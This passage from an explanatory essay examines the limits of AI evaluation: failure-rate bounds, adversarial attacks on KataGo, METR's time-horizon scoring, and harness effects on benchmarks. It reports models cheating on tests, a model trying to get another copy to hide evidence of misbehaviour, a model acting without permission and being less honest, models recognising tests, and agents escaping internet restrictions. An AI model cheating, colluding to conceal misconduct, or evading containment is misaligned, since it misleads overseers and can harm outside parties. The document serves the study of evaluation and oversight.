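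Comparing averages therefore takes fewer runs than ruling out failures. *CRAX* uses ten seeds because its confidence intervals for the mean narrowed quickly up to five seeds and only slowly after that. But the upper limit on the failure rate falls from 45% after five safe runs to 26% after ten. After ten, it is still nearly nine times as high as after 100.

Testing each agent for longer doesn't solve this. If one trained agent completes 10,000 independent test episodes without a failure, the same formula, with episodes in place of runs, gives an upper bound of 0.03% on its failure rate per episode. That is strong evidence about this agent under the test conditions, but $n$ is still 1 for the method, and the failure rate among training runs could still be 95%. This matters when the team has to train a new agent, perhaps because the robot has a new motor.

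Both kinds of limit also depend on future conditions resembling the test. More tests of the same kind can't show what happens when conditions change, just as more tests with the coin in its usual place couldn't have shown what the CoinRun agents would do when it was moved.

### A Go program that lost to a weak player

Searching for conditions in which an agent fails can give a very different result from testing it in ordinary ones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained opponents to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, while the opponents learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and could consult its network to predict its replies. During games they could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

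The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, so it didn't look ahead when choosing moves. The opponent won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo that blocked this trick, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games in a new test. By the zero-failure formula, the protected program's chance of losing to this opponent is at most about 0.3% per game.

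They next trained a second opponent, which won all 1,048 games against the protected program. The 0.3% figure was correct for the first opponent but did not apply to the second.

KataGo lost fewer games when it searched more, but it still lost most of them. With 4,096 search steps per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players, the unprotected program lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million steps per move, it lost 72% of 50 games. The opponent exploited KataGo's misjudgement of large ring-shaped groups of stones. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost such a group.

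Human amateurs could beat the winning opponent, although it had used about 14% as much training computation as KataGo. KataGo was strong against ordinary players, but that strength didn't limit how badly it could play in positions that its training had rarely or never covered. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the opponent's strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

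KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions of this kind. The existing opponent's win rate gradually fell, and in one test it won none of 50 games. After further training against the improved program, the opponent won 47% of 400 games.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied later versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated between training an attacker and training the program to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, to check whether the convolutional design caused the vulnerability. The table shows how often a newly trained opponent beat each program at 65,536 search steps per move.

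| Defence | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from known attack positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. Another new opponent beat the program from the nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 search steps, but in only 4% at 4,096. The original KataGo had lost almost every game at 4,096 steps. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to correct a mistake they all share.

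Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and most machines don't face an opponent that has trained against a copy of them. As far as the researchers knew, no one had exploited these weaknesses in KataGo, which had been in public use since 2019. Its record in ordinary games is still the relevant evidence for someone who wants a practice partner. But when people have a motive to defeat a system, its failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to how often it will fail against them, because an attacker who finds one weakness can use it again in every game.

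A search for attacks can prove that a weakness exists, but a search that finds nothing may only have been too short. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and they suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. Most of the computation goes into building that collection. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender.

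## GPT-5.6 Sol: one model, three measured time horizons

When a language model writes software, its testers have to decide what counts as success, whereas in Go the rules settle who has won. When METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's result varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on what counted as success. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do and whether those abilities could be dangerous.

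### From human working time to a fitted curve

METR measures a model's ability by its *50% time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish such tasks in far less than two hours.

METR calculates the horizon in four steps:

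1. Estimate how long each task takes a person, using attempts by people with relevant skills. The first version of the method, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), used 170 tasks.
2. Let the model attempt each task several times (about eight, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*) and score the attempts automatically.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
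4. Read off the human time at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h\,-\,\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. If $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. A hypothetical model with a horizon of four hours and a steepness of 0.6 would complete 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of 48 minutes or less.

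The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, objects to the 50% level. He writes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter.

Having too few long tasks is a bigger problem than the number of attempts. METR can locate a model's time horizon only if its suite includes tasks that are too hard for the model. When it tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, and points out that nobody could tell whether the apparent jump over earlier models was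 real.

The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain.

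### Three ways to score a cheating attempt

METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a flaw in the test, or uses a method that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same *harness*, the software that gives a model its prompts, tools, memory and limits. It got three very different time horizons depending on how it scored these attempts.

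| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

The measured time horizon depends on how METR scores cheating attempts. Suppose the model attempts one long task eight times, with two honest successes, two honest failures and four cheating attempts. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR discards those attempts and 75% if cheating counts as success. Only a few long tasks determine the upper end of the curve, so changes like this on several of them change the horizon substantially.

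METR normally counts cheating as failure. This assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, so it may understate the ability of a model that takes shortcuts on tasks it could solve. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that cheating is unrelated to difficulty. If the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts overstate its ability. For Sol, discarding also left no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model passes the automatic check by any means, which is of little use to someone who wants working software.

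Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the lowest estimate put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model. The highest estimate was 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, as METR's earlier chart indicated, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

METR didn't consider any of the three time horizons a robust measurement. It added that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so even the usual scoring rule might give a different result with other instructions. The boat that collected power-ups instead of finishing its race exploited a badly chosen score in a similar way. But the boat's score was its training reward, and researchers could see from a video what the boat was doing. METR had to identify cheating in long records of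 software work, and its estimate depends on how well it did so.

### A conclusion without a reliable measurement

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models in software and research.

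METR had a firmer basis for its earlier assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and found this in line with the trend. A much longer horizon would have been a warning. For Sol, METR had no usable horizon to compare with the trend, so it couldn't tell from the trend whether Sol departed from it. The only other check METR named was the developer's benchmark scores.

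Later evidence makes the conclusion more plausible. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's new evaluations of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The updated suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If newer models fail at such work, Sol probably couldn't have automated AI research in June.

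Progress continued on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about one working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Astra came out after Sol, so if it manages about 40 hours, 270 hours for Sol looks far too high as a measure of honest work, although METR had changed the tasks in between.

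Horizons on METR's tasks don't transfer easily to other work. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the sample of people is small and biased. METR acknowledges that automatic scoring limits how open-ended a task can be, and that no task involves working with or against other agents.

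Using data from inside AI companies, Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models complete 80% of real tasks lasting about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his correction for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He estimates that an extrapolation of METR's 80% horizons is 33 times too long for OpenAI's internal work. Part of the gap arises because METR's figures describe generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may work up to ten times as fast. Even a full tenfold correction would leave the extrapolation about three times too long.

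The research institute Epoch AI also tried models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day

A model can get two different scores on one test even when nobody suspects cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at several levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it acts.

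| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it grows long. These two features mattered far more than reasoning effort. With no reasoning effort in the adapter, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best score in the standard harness.

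ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports both scores because the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter measures a model with the memory features its developer built for it. Someone who plans to use Astra with those features has good reason to prefer the adapter score, but comparing one model's adapter score with another's standard score is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's adapter score of 99.9% spread alongside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra still had a large lead with 62.7%.

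OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already attributed Sol's gain to retained reasoning and condensed history. Comparing Astra's adapter score with Sol's standard score therefore repeats the error of the maths papers that measured their gains from an understated baseline.

Faulty tasks can also distort scores. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model solves a problem if its code change passes a set of tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Remembering the original solution can help a model pass a faulty test that would reject an equally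 good solution written another way. Another OpenAI audit that year found faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

Researchers from the 2010s would recognize much of this. A harness can raise a score without any change to the model, as unreported code did for PPO, and a time horizon that depends on a few long tasks is fragile in the same way as an average over a few runs. But outsiders can't retrain Sol to check its results, whereas a student with one graphics processor could retrain PPO and find the discrepancy. METR needed OpenAI's permission to see Sol's full reasoning, and signed a confidentiality agreement first. Language models also now write in their reasoning about whether they are being tested, which Atari agents couldn't do.

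### What tests of a released model can establish

Testing the exact model that people will use, under realistic conditions, supports claims about how it behaves as an agent. Those claims must specify the harness, because the same network may act differently with other tools, memory or instructions.

Realistic test conditions are hard to arrange. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that the company's staff had begun to use. They saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests from the incidents. It reports that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in use, and it recommends that tests match real use in the kind and length of the work. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI learned what to test for only after the failures had happened.

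Good results for one model don't carry over to its successor. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, said the newer model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to act without permission. OpenAI hopes to run more reinforcement learning on the same base model. If it trains several versions and picks the first one that passes, that version needs new tests, just as a tuned method needs new random seeds.

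A claim that a kind of *training* reduces deception is a method claim, so testing it requires repeated training runs, which are rarely affordable for large models. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published a study in which they trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. In tests unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

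The comparison used two training runs, one for each model. Two successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 78% among future runs, according to the zero-failure formula used for safe robots. The large drop in two different models is better evidence than this limit suggests, because a lucky seed is unlikely to have caused both, but it doesn't show how often the training would fail.

### Models that recognize a test

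The study had another problem that more training runs wouldn't have solved. The models' written reasoning often showed that they believed they were being tested. They took fewer covert actions when the researchers altered this reasoning to make them more aware of being tested, and more when the researchers made them less aware. OpenAI and Apollo therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from models behaving well because they recognized the test.

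Extra test episodes don't help if the model can distinguish them from real use. The CoinRun researchers could move the coin and see what their agent did. A similar test here requires situations that the model can't distinguish from real use, and these are likely to be harder to create for more capable models.

METR saw much the same in GPT-5.6 Sol, which often reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR of incidents during internal use, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, reasoning that because OpenAI had caught and reported the misbehaviour, it would probably catch more dangerous tendencies too. This is a weak inference, because monitors catch the failures that are easy to notice. METR writes that it might worry *more* if future models misbehaved less, since they might have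 learned to avoid detection. It thinks ordinary pre-release tests cannot check for this without deep access to a company's internal systems.

### Outside evaluators and safety cases

Such access was among the main proposals of 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI promised to do the same. METR was already working inside Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up AI research, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Naam, METR estimated that the company's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. It judged that AI-assisted research probably explained most of this acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs account for much of it.

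Readers can't easily decide between them. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's report, Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions freely but removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help competitors. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. For the Sol report, OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR takes no money from the large AI companies but accepts free computing credits from them.

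Auditors could check such work against a common standard. On 29 September, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for outside auditors but has no legal force. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi.

OpenAI's own proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, appeared on the same day as the accord. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* describes how aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. They have an advantage over benchmark scores because the developer has to state its claims and how each piece of evidence supports them, so a critic can challenge a particular step.

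The proposal covers only the reinforcement learning stage. Among its recommendations, as listed in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, are:

- Remove training tasks that reward cheating.
- Track whether models recognize tests, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
- Keep the automatic graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its intentions there.
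- Store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Zvi doubts the plan would be enough, but thinks it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

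By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI therefore builds the model, writes the argument for its safety, and judges whether that argument is good enough.

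OpenAI now relies heavily on containment during training because it can't yet be sure how a model will behave. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. Whether a model can reach the internet depends on the surrounding computers, so testing this doesn't require dozens of training runs or assume that the model is honest. But such tests can miss a weakness. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face, and OpenAI tightened its controls in response. In September, another agent found a gap in the internet restrictions and used it to query a public chatbot.
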